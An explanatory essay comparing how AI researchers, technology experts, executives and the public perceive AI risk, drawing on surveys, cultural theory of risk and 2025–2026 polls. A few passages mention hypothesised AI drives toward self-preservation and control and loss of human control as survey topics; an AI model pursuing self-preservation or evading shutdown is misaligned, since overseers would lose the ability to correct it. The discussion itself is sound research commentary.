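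This result is only a rough guide to attitudes toward AI, because only one of the seven threats was AI and the clusters overlapped heavily. Their separation score was 0.10, where 1 would mean completely distinct groups. Generative AI seemed much less familiar than any other threat, even to the most knowledgeable cluster.

IT staff were also more inclined than other workers to think they were safer than their peers. Carbone and colleagues asked participants to compare their own risk with that of people of the same age and IT expertise, on a scale from −2 (much less at risk) to 2. The average was −1.12 among IT staff and −0.56 among others. Expertise alone cannot justify the lower figure, because participants were comparing themselves with people who had the same expertise. Something similar could have lowered the experts' ratings in the German study, which also asked about personal risk, since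 an AI researcher might feel safe from AI without thinking that other people are safe.

### Why "experts worry less" is too simple

The best-known evidence that experts are calmer than the public about AI comes from the United States. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compared 5,410 adults, surveyed in August 2024, with a separate sample of AI experts. According to eWeek, 47 per cent of the 1,013 experts were more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 11 per cent of the public. Fifteen per cent of experts were more concerned than excited, compared with 51 per cent of the public.

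This gap looks far wider than the German one, partly because Pew asked only which feeling was stronger, so an expert could be very worried about AI and still count as excited. Both surveys of the public took place in 2024 or earlier, before much of AI's recent progress, so opinions may have changed.

Pew Research Center also found that both experts and the public wanted more personal control over AI and worried that regulation would not go far enough. The experts' worry suggests that they think AI poses risks that need regulating.

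Bao and colleagues (2025) treated risk and benefit separately. They surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and used latent profile analysis, which groups people by the pattern of their answers. Among the scientists, 40.9 per cent saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21.2 per cent of the public. A survey that asked only for an overall verdict on AI could count many of these scientists as optimists, even though they see high risks in it.

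The German study also suggests this, even though its experts saw less risk on average. High perceived risk predicted low perceived benefit much less strongly among the experts than among the public, which makes experts more likely to see a lot of both. If ratings were normally distributed, the two correlations imply that about 20 per cent of experts, but only 14 per cent of the public, would be above their own group's median on both risk and benefit.

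Members of the public also differ in how much they worry about AI. Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, applied a similar method to Pew's data on the public and found four groups, which they labelled "Extreme Alarm" (29.1 per cent), "Concerned Pragmatists" (42.8 per cent), "Moderate Skeptics" (17.5 per cent) and "AI Ambivalent" (10.6 per cent). The people most concerned about AI also tended to see more danger on the roads, so some of their alarm may reflect a general tendency to see danger, as the toxicologists' ratings did. An earlier study, *Whose AI?* (2022), identified an indifferent group that saw little risk and little benefit.

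Experts can also be more pessimistic than the public about some harms. Imagining the Digital Future's *Comparing general public views with expert opinions* gives the percentage of the public and of technology experts who expected AI to affect various parts of life more negatively than positively.

| | Public | Technology experts |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 66 | 79 |
| Wealth inequality | 37 | 70 |
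| Politics and elections | 51 | 67 |
| Basic human rights | 41 | 54 |
| Civility in society | 40 | 52 |
| Relationships with others | 46 | 46 |
| Employment opportunities | 55 | 43 |

The largest gap was over inequality, where experts were 33 points more pessimistic than the public. Employment was the only one of these seven areas in which the public was more pessimistic. Familiarity with technology can hardly explain why experts worried less about jobs but more about privacy. Experts may know more about how much data companies collect, and their skills may make them less afraid of unemployment. The German experts saw more risk than the public did in an AI that knew everything about them, but much less threat to their own careers.

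"Technology experts" is a broader category than AI researchers, and survey results may also depend on which experts respond. On the LEAP forecasting panel, for example, experts expect more harm from AI than the public does.

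## What AI researchers say worries them

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London asked AI researchers what worried them most about AI, and only about 3 per cent named existential risk. Less than a year earlier, the research group AI Impacts had asked AI researchers how likely advanced AI was to have extremely bad outcomes for humanity, such as extinction. The median answer was 5 per cent, and more than a third of respondents said at least 10 per cent. The profession can therefore appear calm or alarmed about extinction, depending on which survey is cited.

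### One greatest worry

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes the UCL survey. The survey team emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on a large preprint site since 2020 and analysed 4,260 replies, which came from about 4 per cent of those invited. The stated response rate of 7.6 per cent is higher because it counts everyone who started the questionnaire. Of the 4,260 respondents, 77 per cent worked in universities or research organisations and 81 per cent were men.

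The researchers were much more positive about AI than the British public. Only 9 per cent thought its risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28 per cent of the public in a 2023 survey by the Office for National Statistics. Fewer than 1 per cent thought AI could not improve people's lives, compared with 36 per cent of the public. But when picking possible harms from a list, both groups most often chose disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, and the researchers' was less contact between people.

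The researchers worked in 92 countries and answered a year after the public did, so the exact sizes of the gaps don't mean much, although researchers based in Britain answered much like the rest. As with the German scenarios and Just Capital's executives, the gap was wide over the benefits of AI and narrow over its harms.

A list can suggest answers to people, so O'Donovan and colleagues also left a blank box under the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" A team member read the 3,718 answers and sorted them by hand into 51 categories, placing some in two or three.

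| Greatest worry | Share of answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6 |
| Misuse | 9.9 |
| Misinformation | 8.8 |
| Jobs | 7.1 |
| Public misunderstanding of AI | 5.4 |
| Hype | 5.1 |
| Bias | 4.5 |
| Alignment and control | 4.0 |
| Existential risk | 3.4 |
| Superintelligent or sentient AI | 2.0 |
| Human disempowerment | 1.0 |

No worry dominated, and how common each one looks depends partly on how the team defined the categories. The last four categories in the table all concern AI that humans might fail to control. If no answer was counted twice, together they make up 10.4 per cent of answers, about the same as malicious use. For this reason, the main coder, Karanam, concedes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3 per cent figure "doesn't tell the full story". However, the other categories can be merged too. Nearly a quarter of answers mentioned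 malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, so loss of control would still not come first.

Karanam also found that few people who wrote about misuse explained what they meant. Some may have been thinking of fake reviews and others of engineered viruses. Those thinking of viruses could be very worried about catastrophe without mentioning extinction or rogue AI.

### The probability of disaster

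*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results of an AI Impacts survey of people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals in the previous year. In October 2023, 2,778 people, or 15 per cent of those contacted, took part and were paid.

Participants had to assume that someone will eventually build "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They divided 100 per cent probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The extremely bad outcome received a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 9 per cent, and 38 per cent of participants gave it at least a 10 per cent chance.

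Each participant also answered one of three questions directly about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The medians were 5 or 10 per cent, and between 41 and 51 per cent of participants gave at least a 10 per cent chance. That share was 51 per cent among people asked about extinction caused by *human inability to control* AI, and 47 per cent among those asked about extinction from AI advances of any kind. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the first outcome can't be more likely than the second. The four-point difference could be due to chance, but it is a reason not to treat these probabilities as precise.

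Even so, 68 per cent of participants thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists, or about a third of the whole sample, also gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome.

### How both results can be true

A researcher might think that criminals are almost certain to do serious harm with AI in the next few years, and that AI has a 5 per cent chance of eventually causing human extinction. Asked for one greatest worry, this person might well write "criminals". UCL would count that answer under malicious use, while AI Impacts would count the same person as a typical respondent. In the AI Impacts survey, 38 per cent of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 per cent chance. Even if the two samples had identical views, and everyone who named existential risk to UCL belonged to that group, about nine in ten of the group would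 have named something else.

The AI Impacts data support this reading. Grace and colleagues asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Eighty-six per cent of participants said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 79 per cent said the same of the manipulation of public opinion. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals ranked seventh. So people who gave high probabilities of extinction also put misinformation first, as UCL's respondents and the British public did when choosing from a list.

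They made a similar distinction about their own work. Participants read a summary of an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warned that a highly capable system would follow people's instructions literally, even when the result was not what they intended. Fifty-four per cent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. Yet they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

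This is consistent but odd. A 5 per cent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, far more than disinformation is likely to cause. In *Rating the Risks*, experts' judgments followed the number of deaths a hazard caused each year. If AI researchers judged risk that way, and believed their own probabilities, extinction should have been a much more common answer to UCL's question. Perhaps they give more weight to harms that are already happening or that they can do something about. Or perhaps "5 per cent" is what careful people write when they can't rule something out.

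Researchers can also hold a dramatic belief without seeming to feel much about it. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), a first-person essay by an academic AI researcher, describes colleagues who expect AI to overtake people at all intellectual work soon, but whose daily lives don't seem to have changed. The essay also traces academics' reluctance to speculate to the "AI winters", when the field had a bad reputation for failing to keep futuristic promises and researchers learned to stress what they could already demonstrate. Researchers can keep to that habit when answering an open-ended question about their worries, but not when giving a probability of extinction.

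### The dispute over the questions

Some AI researchers objected to the AI Impacts survey as soon as its results appeared. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of the questions were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that some required respondents to assume the arrival of machines that not every researcher expects. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction.

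Others pointed out that AI Impacts has received funding from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and has come to treat AI as a leading threat to humanity.

Dietterich's point about the assumption applies to the five-outcome question, but it can't explain the results as a whole. The three direct questions about extinction were only about future AI advances, and they produced more answers of 10 per cent or above.

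Van Erven's objection is harder to answer. If people have no particular mechanism in mind, small changes in a question can have large effects on their answers. Participants in the survey gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform humans at every *task* by 2047, and the same chance that machines would be able to do every *occupation* by 2116, although the two events are nearly the same. In an earlier study that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on whether they had first seen the odds of other rare events. AI researchers are probably less suggestible because they are used to working with numbers, but nobody has repeated the experiment on them.

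Another worry is that the respondents were unrepresentative. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics and probably attracted junior researchers with less email to answer. Leaving out those conferences may well have affected the results, but attracting junior researchers probably didn't, because Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to how likely people thought an extremely bad outcome was. The survey also didn't mainly attract people with a special interest in the subject, since only about 10 per cent of participants had thought a great deal about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI.

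O'Donovan and colleagues make a more basic criticism, that AI Impacts treated researchers as forecasters with privileged access to the future, and that asking for probabilities hides how uncertain and divided researchers are. The first point seems fair, and Grace's team itself warns that AI experts are not expert forecasters. The second seems less fair, because the AI Impacts survey did show a good deal of uncertainty. In it, 64 per cent of participants gave some chance to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, and their answers ranged from near-certain triumph to near-certain disaster.

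Katja Grace's defence, made before the UCL survey, was that at least one survey should find out whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. UCL's question can't establish this, because the result could be 3 per cent whether the other 97 per cent thought extinction was impossible or ranked it a close second.

This matters because O'Donovan and colleagues present the small figure as a corrective to the field of AI safety, which they think dwells on speculative risks, and as a sign that researchers see AI as a "normal technology". But 51 per cent of their respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable. The survey did not define AGI, so some of them may have meant something modest by it. Still, people who think AGI is inevitable do not obviously see AI as a normal technology.

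### Whether knowing more makes researchers worry less

If familiarity reduces perceived risk, the AI researchers who know most should worry least. But it is hard to decide which kind of knowledge should count, because an expert at training image classifiers may have read nothing about how an advanced system might escape human control.

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The 111 who replied rated how well they knew four ideas from machine learning and four from AI safety.

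Two of the safety ideas bear directly on whether people could lose control of AI. "Instrumental convergence" is the prediction that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as preserving themselves, whatever their final goals are. "Scalable oversight" means methods for supervising systems that have become more capable than their supervisors. Sixty-three per cent of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it, and 58 per cent were in the same position on scalable oversight. Twenty-one per cent knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. (The paper's abstract gives 21 per cent as the share who had *heard* of it, which is a slip.)

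Respondents who knew more about AI safety concepts tended to be more worried. The better they knew instrumental convergence, the less they agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, with a correlation of −0.23. Of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15 per cent agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41 per cent of the others. The most concerned respondents knew slightly less about machine learning, however.

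So concern may be lower among people familiar with the technology and higher among those familiar with the arguments about its dangers. Grace and colleagues found support for the second part in the AI Impacts survey, which had a far larger sample. Participants who had thought more about AI risk considered extremely bad outcomes more likely.

However, a correlation of −0.23 accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in people's answers, and a few people may have produced much of it. Field recruited most of the survey's AI safety researchers through the fellowship that funded the work. The published percentages and averages imply that only seven or eight safety researchers took part, alongside 14 people from industry.

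| Average agreement (1 to 5) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The safety researchers differ so much from everyone else that they alone could account for more than half of the correlation, if they were also as familiar with instrumental convergence as one would expect. Testing whether familiarity matters among other AI researchers would require excluding the safety researchers and recalculating the correlation.

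The vocabulary test may also underestimate what people know. Fifty-one per cent of respondents agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. This is roughly the claim of instrumental convergence, a term most of them barely knew. They may have met the idea under another name or worked it out for themselves.

Even if the correlation is real, it doesn't show what causes it. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not having read the research. But people who already fear AI are more likely to read about its dangers, and people who find the subject far-fetched have little reason to learn its terms. Not knowing those terms doesn't mean they are missing a good reason to worry. Something else, such as thinking that AGI will arrive soon, could also make people both read more and worry more.

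Field's survey included a small experiment that could have distinguished between these possibilities. Each respondent read one of four short, randomly assigned texts. Three were warnings about technology, including one by Russell, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but not by enough to rule out chance, and people reacted much the same to an emotional warning as to the news article. Only 87 people continued past this stage, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. Five minutes of reading is also a poor substitute for years of familiarity. The results don't support Field's suggestion, but they are only weak evidence against it.

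### Those closest and those one step removed

People with a little experience of AI may be less concerned about it than people with either none or a lot. The familiarity explanation assumes instead that concern falls steadily as people get closer to a technology. Grace and colleagues mention a 2023 poll of American voters in which the third who had tried AI were less concerned than those who hadn't. The AI researchers in their own data, who had far more experience than either group, were about as concerned as the voters who had never tried it. The comparison is tentative because the questions were not identical and few people had used a chatbot for long when the poll took place.

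The sociologist Donald MacKenzie described a similar curve, the "certainty trough", after studying the guidance systems of nuclear missiles. The engineers and scientists who produce the knowledge behind a technology see the failed tests and awkward assumptions, so they are fairly uncertain about it. People one step removed, such as managers or officials who are committed to the technology and rely on others' results, are the most certain. Outsiders who distrust the enterprise are very uncertain. A graph of uncertainty against distance from the technical work therefore dips in the middle.

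For AI, this would put many executives in the trough, because they have a stake in the technology and hear about it mostly in summary. Charter's finding that executives trusted AI more than ordinary employees would fit this.

O'Donovan and colleagues think their results support the idea that "distance lends enchantment" in AI. But they didn't ask respondents how certain they were, and researchers may have many different worries as a group while each is quite sure of their own. They also compared researchers with the public, but the theory predicts high uncertainty among both the people closest to a technology and its distrustful critics. To test it, they would have needed to include people in between, such as executives or investors.

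It is also unclear who is closest to AI. A university researcher who published one paper on computer vision counts as an AI researcher in both large surveys, but may know the most capable models only as a customer. The people who can see those models' failures firsthand mostly work at frontier AI companies, and some of what they see is confidential. Besides, the theory is about how certain people are, not how dangerous they think AI is. An engineer who is unsure what a model will do could reasonably be more frightened than an executive who is sure, or could decline to predict anything.

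### Companies, universities and the missing engineers

Toxicologists in industry tended to see less risk than those in universities. In the UCL survey, the difference between AI researchers in companies and those in universities is small and inconsistent. Company researchers were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI, and none gave environmental damage as their greatest worry, compared with 2 per cent of university researchers. But they were more likely to worry most about jobs (9 per cent, compared with 7) and about hype (7 per cent, compared with 4), and Karanam reports that about the same share of each group named existential risk.

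Company researchers had the clearest financial interest in the question about training data, because AI companies need enormous amounts of text and images, and paying for all of it would be expensive. If employers' interests shaped researchers' opinions, industry researchers and academics should differ here, but O'Donovan and colleagues found no significant difference between them. In the raw figures, 47 per cent of academics, 43 per cent of industry researchers and 37 per cent of the British public said that companies should need creators' explicit permission. Tech Brew (2025) therefore reported that academics sided with the public and were even more likely to hold this view. However, a quarter of the public had answered "don't know", and among people who gave an opinion, the share in favour of explicit permission was between 45 and 50 per cent in all three groups.

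Field's industry respondents were slightly more inclined than the academics to call catastrophic risks overstated, but one group had only 14 people, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The industry respondents were also slightly less inclined to think that people can always turn AI off.

These comparisons reveal little about engineers, and claims about how engineers see AI risk are usually based on data about people who write papers. UCL and AI Impacts both found their respondents through published papers, so the company employees they reached were mostly researchers. Field's industry category combined engineers with researchers. An engineer who connects a purchased model to a bank's computer systems and never publishes would have had little chance of being in any of the three surveys. The nearest evidence comes from the IT staff in the Italian study, most of whom were probably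 not building AI.

### Opinion on slowing down

By late 2026, researchers seemed more willing to slow AI development. Sandle (2026) reported on November 7 in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development.

The earlier surveys provide two rough baselines. In October 2023, Grace and colleagues asked participants what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future.

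| Preferred rate of progress, 2023 | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| Much slower | 5 |
| Somewhat slower | 30 |
| Current speed | 27 |
| Somewhat faster | 23 |
| Much faster | 16 |

In the 2024 UCL survey, about four in ten researchers rejected the idea that AI should be developed as quickly as possible and 29 per cent supported it, according to Tech Brew. Those who rejected it presumably included everyone who wanted a slowdown and some people who were content with the current pace, so probably no more than about 40 per cent wanted a slowdown in 2024. If the surveys reached similar people, support for a slowdown has since risen by at least ten points, and by at least fifteen since 2023.

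That assumption is doubtful. The headline result doesn't include who took part, how many there were or what other answers they could choose, and any of these could shift the result by ten points. The word "frontier" also matters, because a researcher might want the largest companies to slow down and still want faster progress on medical AI. That person could have chosen "somewhat faster" in 2023 without having changed their mind since. AI Impacts also told participants to assume that any change of speed would affect all projects equally, which removes the fear of being overtaken by a rival. Without that instruction, a slowdown would have been harder to support.

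A real shift is plausible, though. The 2023 and 2024 surveys predate much of AI's recent progress, and *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* observes that researchers can now hardly name a concrete task they are sure AI won't manage soon. Academics who dislike speculating now have to speculate less. Sandle presents unease about the pace of development as having spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners. That spread began well before 2026, since more than a third of the AI Impacts participants already preferred slower progress.

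Worry about AI does not necessarily lead to support for slowing it down. In the UCL survey, O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely than those who didn't to name existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry (5 per cent compared with 1 per cent). They were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. The researchers who named that worry may not be the same ones who wanted speed. But someone convinced that AGI is inevitable has less reason to ask for a delay, and may prefer that their own country or employer develops it first.

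## Worldview, party and attitudes to AI

According to cultural theory, people's views on government restrictions often shape how dangerous they think something is. People who dislike the likely remedy, such as regulation of business, tend to doubt the danger, while people who would welcome the remedy anyway tend to believe in it. If this is true of AI, executives and researchers could disagree about its risks because they want different kinds of society, even if they know the same facts.

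### The theory and its scales

Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky applied the theory to modern hazards, mainly environmental ones, in *Risk and Culture* (1982). In their account, egalitarians already blame industry for inequality, so they readily believe that industry also poisons the air. Individualists dismiss this belief because they see that it would lead to restrictions on commerce. Hierarchists dismiss it too, because it implies that the people in charge are incompetent.

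Karl Dake, Wildavsky's doctoral student, tested the theory in 1991 with answers from residents of San Francisco and Oakland, whom he scored on separate scales for hierarchy, egalitarianism and individualism. The Yale law professor Dan Kahan writes in *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk* that later researchers often found people's answers within one of these scales inconsistent. He adds that the same person could score high on opposing worldviews, in which case the theory doesn't predict what that person will fear.

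Kahan's version of the theory, cultural cognition, uses two scales that each run between opposites, so nobody can be at both ends of the same scale. These are some of the statements.

| Scale | One end | Other end |
|---|---|---|
| Individualist to communitarian | "Government regulations are almost always a waste of everyone's time and money." | "It's society's responsibility to make sure everyone's basic needs are met." |
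| Hierarchical to egalitarian | "We have gone too far in pushing equal rights in this country." | "Our society would be better off if the distribution of wealth was more equal." |

People rate their agreement with each statement, for example from 1 to 6. Researchers reverse the answers to the communitarian and egalitarian statements, so that a 2 becomes a 5, and then combine the answers on each scale. Someone who gives 5 to the statement about regulations and 2 to the one about basic needs is therefore fairly individualist on both. The two scales together define four groups, such as hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians.

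In American samples, both scales have a reliability above 0.70, where 1 means perfectly consistent answers. But Douglas thought the statements had an American feel, and Kahan suspects they would work poorly in other countries. They would not have suited the UCL survey, because its AI researchers worked in 92 countries.

Kahan also differs from Douglas and Wildavsky on how worldviews shape beliefs about risk. They argued that people hold certain beliefs about risk because those beliefs support their way of life, which leaves the psychological process unclear. Kahan thinks worldviews work through processes that Slovic and others identified, such as judging a technology by how one feels about it. An egalitarian who dislikes large companies might therefore dread what they make. On this view, worldview and dread are compatible explanations, since worldview could be why one person dreads AI and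 another doesn't.

### The nanotechnology experiment

In *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008) tested whether the same information would make people with different worldviews disagree more. In December 2006, when more than 80 per cent of Americans had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, they gave about 1,500 people a short definition of it. About 350 others read the definition plus one paragraph on its possible benefits, such as better medical treatments, and one on its possible harm to health, the environment and privacy. Everyone then rated nanotechnology from 1 (the risks greatly outweigh the benefits) to 4 (the benefits greatly outweigh the risks).

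| Average rating | Definition only | Balanced information |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian individualists | 2.56 | 2.60 |
| Hierarchical communitarians | 2.63 | 2.47 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |

The information barely changed the overall average, but it widened the gap between the groups. Hierarchical individualists were slightly less favourable to nanotechnology than egalitarian communitarians among those who read only the definition, but clearly more favourable among those who read both paragraphs. The journal *Nature Nanotechnology* published the experiment as *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2008).

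The changes were small, however, no more than about a sixth of a step on the scale. The researchers also used one-tailed tests, which check for a difference only in the predicted direction and so make statistical significance easier to reach. Even then, the difference between hierarchists and egalitarians was significant only at the lenient 10 per cent level. Individualism seems to have mattered more, since both communitarian groups became warier, including the hierarchical one.

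The experiment also casts doubt on familiarity as an explanation. Among people who read only the definition, 81 per cent of those who already knew something about nanotechnology thought its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 47 per cent of the rest. Capon and colleagues later found a similar pattern in Australia. But if knowledge had made people favourable, reading the two paragraphs should have made those who knew little more favourable, and on average it had no effect on them. People who knew about nanotechnology were also less worried about mad cow disease and private gun ownership, which their knowledge of nanotechnology is unlikely to explain.

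Individualists, men and educated people were more likely to have already heard of nanotechnology. Kahan said in Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology* (2008) that technology enthusiasts learn about new inventions sooner, and that anyone who thinks this knowledge causes their enthusiasm is confusing cause with effect. Reading two paragraphs about a technology is a poor substitute for real familiarity with it, but Kahan's warning applies equally to surveys that compare AI users with non-users.

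### The white male effect

In 1994 James Flynn, Slovic and C. K. Mertz found that white American men rated a wide range of hazards as less risky than white women and non-white men and women did. Most of the difference came from about 30 per cent of the white men, whose ratings were very low. In 2007 Kahan and colleagues linked this "white male effect" to worldview in a study of about 1,800 Americans. Hierarchical and individualist white men were the least worried, especially when critics called activities important to their identity dangerous. The researchers concluded that people resist such claims to protect their standing in their own group.

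That could apply to many American executives, whose standing depends on the success of business. But the pattern may be weaker for AI. In *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), an American survey, women were more concerned about AI than men and more opposed to its development, but being white was unrelated to any attitude measured. Looking at sex and race separately could still miss an effect limited to one group of white men.

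### How much worldview explains

Kahan's criticism of Dake's scales offers another possible reply, besides the one from Marris and colleagues, to Sjöberg's objection that worldview explains little of the variation in perceived risk. It suggests that inconsistent answers hide part of a real effect. If a scale has a reliability of 0.5, worldview will appear to explain only half as much of the variation as it really does, so a true figure of 16 per cent would appear as 8.

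A factor that explains only a small percentage of the variation in attitudes can also matter a good deal in politics. Suppose egalitarianism explains 9 per cent of the variation in concern about a technology, a correlation of 0.3. If both are normally distributed, about 60 per cent of the more egalitarian half of the population will have above-average concern, compared with 40 per cent of the other half. That difference is enough to divide two parties, although egalitarianism would be a poor guide to what any one person thinks.

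### Worldview and attitudes to AI

O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues measured both worldview and attitudes to AI in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (2022). In spring 2021 they surveyed 3,524 American adults and 425 students who had just finished a graduate AI course at Georgia Tech, most of whom worked in computing. They measured individualism and egalitarianism with statements adapted from Kahan's, along with two other values, general risk aversion and scepticism about technology.

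The table shows how much of the variation in the public's answers the researchers could explain using characteristics such as age, income and political orientation, with and without the four values.

| Variation explained (%) | Without the four values | With them |
|---|---|---|
| AI will benefit me | 13 | 27 |
| AI will benefit society | 11 | 26 |
| Support for using AI | 46 | 47 |
| Support for managing AI carefully | 9 | 24 |
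| Support for government regulation | 8 | 20 |

The four values explained a further 12 to 15 percentage points in every row except support for using AI, where the model already included perceived benefit and the values had little to add. The method accounts for inconsistent answers, so unreliable scales are unlikely to have hidden a much larger effect. But the gains overstate the role of worldview, because one of the statements about technology, that it "has become dangerous and unmanageable", is almost a question about the risk itself.

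Individualists were more supportive of using AI, as cultural theory predicts, but so were egalitarians, even though the theory predicts that they would be suspicious. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that egalitarians may have hoped automated decisions would weaken unfair hierarchies. That is possible, but if egalitarians had been less supportive, one could as easily have said that they feared biased algorithms and richer technology companies. Cultural theory doesn't make a clear prediction about AI until people agree on whom AI threatens and what the remedy would be. These answers also predate ChatGPT, and egalitarians may have changed their minds since.

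The technology workers were about half a standard deviation less individualist than the public, which on its own should have made them less keen on AI, but their support for using it was more than a point higher on a five-point scale. They were also slightly more egalitarian and much less sceptical about technology, both of which would raise support. Worldview may have contributed to the gap between them and the public, but not through individualism.

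Technology workers and the public equally supported government regulation, and the workers were more likely to want AI "carefully managed". The researchers found only mixed evidence that the workers' careers biased them. The workers saw more social benefit than the public did in self-driving cars, but slightly less in systems that recommend news and products, which earn their industry a lot of money.

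Later research suggests that perceived risk matters more than ideology for views on regulation. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of public preferences about regulating AI, the coefficients for seeing a high risk in AI were 0.63 and 0.53 in two models, compared with 0.09 and 0.17 for being on the left. This comparison may understate the role of ideology, which could also affect how much risk people see. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that politics mattered more for views on regulation among people who saw AI mainly as a risk than among those who saw it mainly as an opportunity.

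### Changes by party

Pollsters rarely measure worldview, but they often record party affiliation. In the United States, Republicans tend to be more hierarchical and individualist than Democrats, so cultural theory predicts that they will fear AI less.

In 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). By June 2025 the parties were level, according to Pew Research Center surveys reported in Anderson and Bishop's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025). Democrats' concern had risen from 31 per cent in 2021 to 51 per cent, while Republicans' had fallen nine points since 2023, to 50 per cent.

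Conservatives' early fear of AI did not make them want more regulation. In O'Shaughnessy's survey, they were more hesitant than liberals about using AI but less supportive of government regulation. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found that Republican local officials surveyed in 2022 and 2023 were also less supportive of regulating AI than other officials. According to cultural theory, conservatives' dislike of regulation should have made them doubt the danger. Perhaps that happens only after politicians and campaigners have linked a danger to a particular remedy.

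Trust in regulators has changed even faster. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports the percentage of each party with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, or in companies to develop and use it responsibly.

| Little or no confidence in… | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
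| The US government | 70 | 61 | 54 | 74 |
| US companies | 60 | 53 | 59 | 65 |

People's general preferences about how society should be ordered are unlikely to change so much in two years. The president changed in that time, and Republicans became less distrustful of federal regulation when their own party controlled the White House, while Democrats became more distrustful.

Party loyalty also seems to affect how people see particular companies. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. For Anthropic, the gap in 2026 was only 1 point. Anthropic had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, which may have helped it with Democrats. A general dislike of big business among Democrats doesn't easily explain the difference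 between the two companies, because it should have hurt Anthropic too.

Unfamiliarity doesn't explain Democrats' growing concern either. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) reports that 27.8 per cent of Democrats used AI at work at least weekly in the last quarter of 2025, compared with 22.5 per cent of Republicans.

Some of the largest changes in attitudes to AI have been within age groups. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited rose from 39 per cent in 2024 to 55 per cent in June 2026, while among people aged 50 to 64 it fell from 56 to 47 per cent. Young adults also became more likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, which seems a simpler explanation for their growing concern than a sudden change of worldview.

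### The polls of 2026

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls by Fox News, CBS News with YouGov, Quinnipiac University, AP-NORC, and The Economist with YouGov. The table gives the percentage of respondents who chose each answer.

| Poll | Answer | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | AI use is moving too quickly | 59 | 64 | 54 |
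| CBS News, September | Companies should slow or stop development | 55 | 68 | 41 |
| Quinnipiac, September | Companies should slow or stop until safety can be evaluated | 77 | Not published | Not published |
| AP-NORC, September | AI is developing too fast | 64 | 76 | 54 |
| The Economist, October | AI is advancing too quickly | 71 | 82 | 59 |

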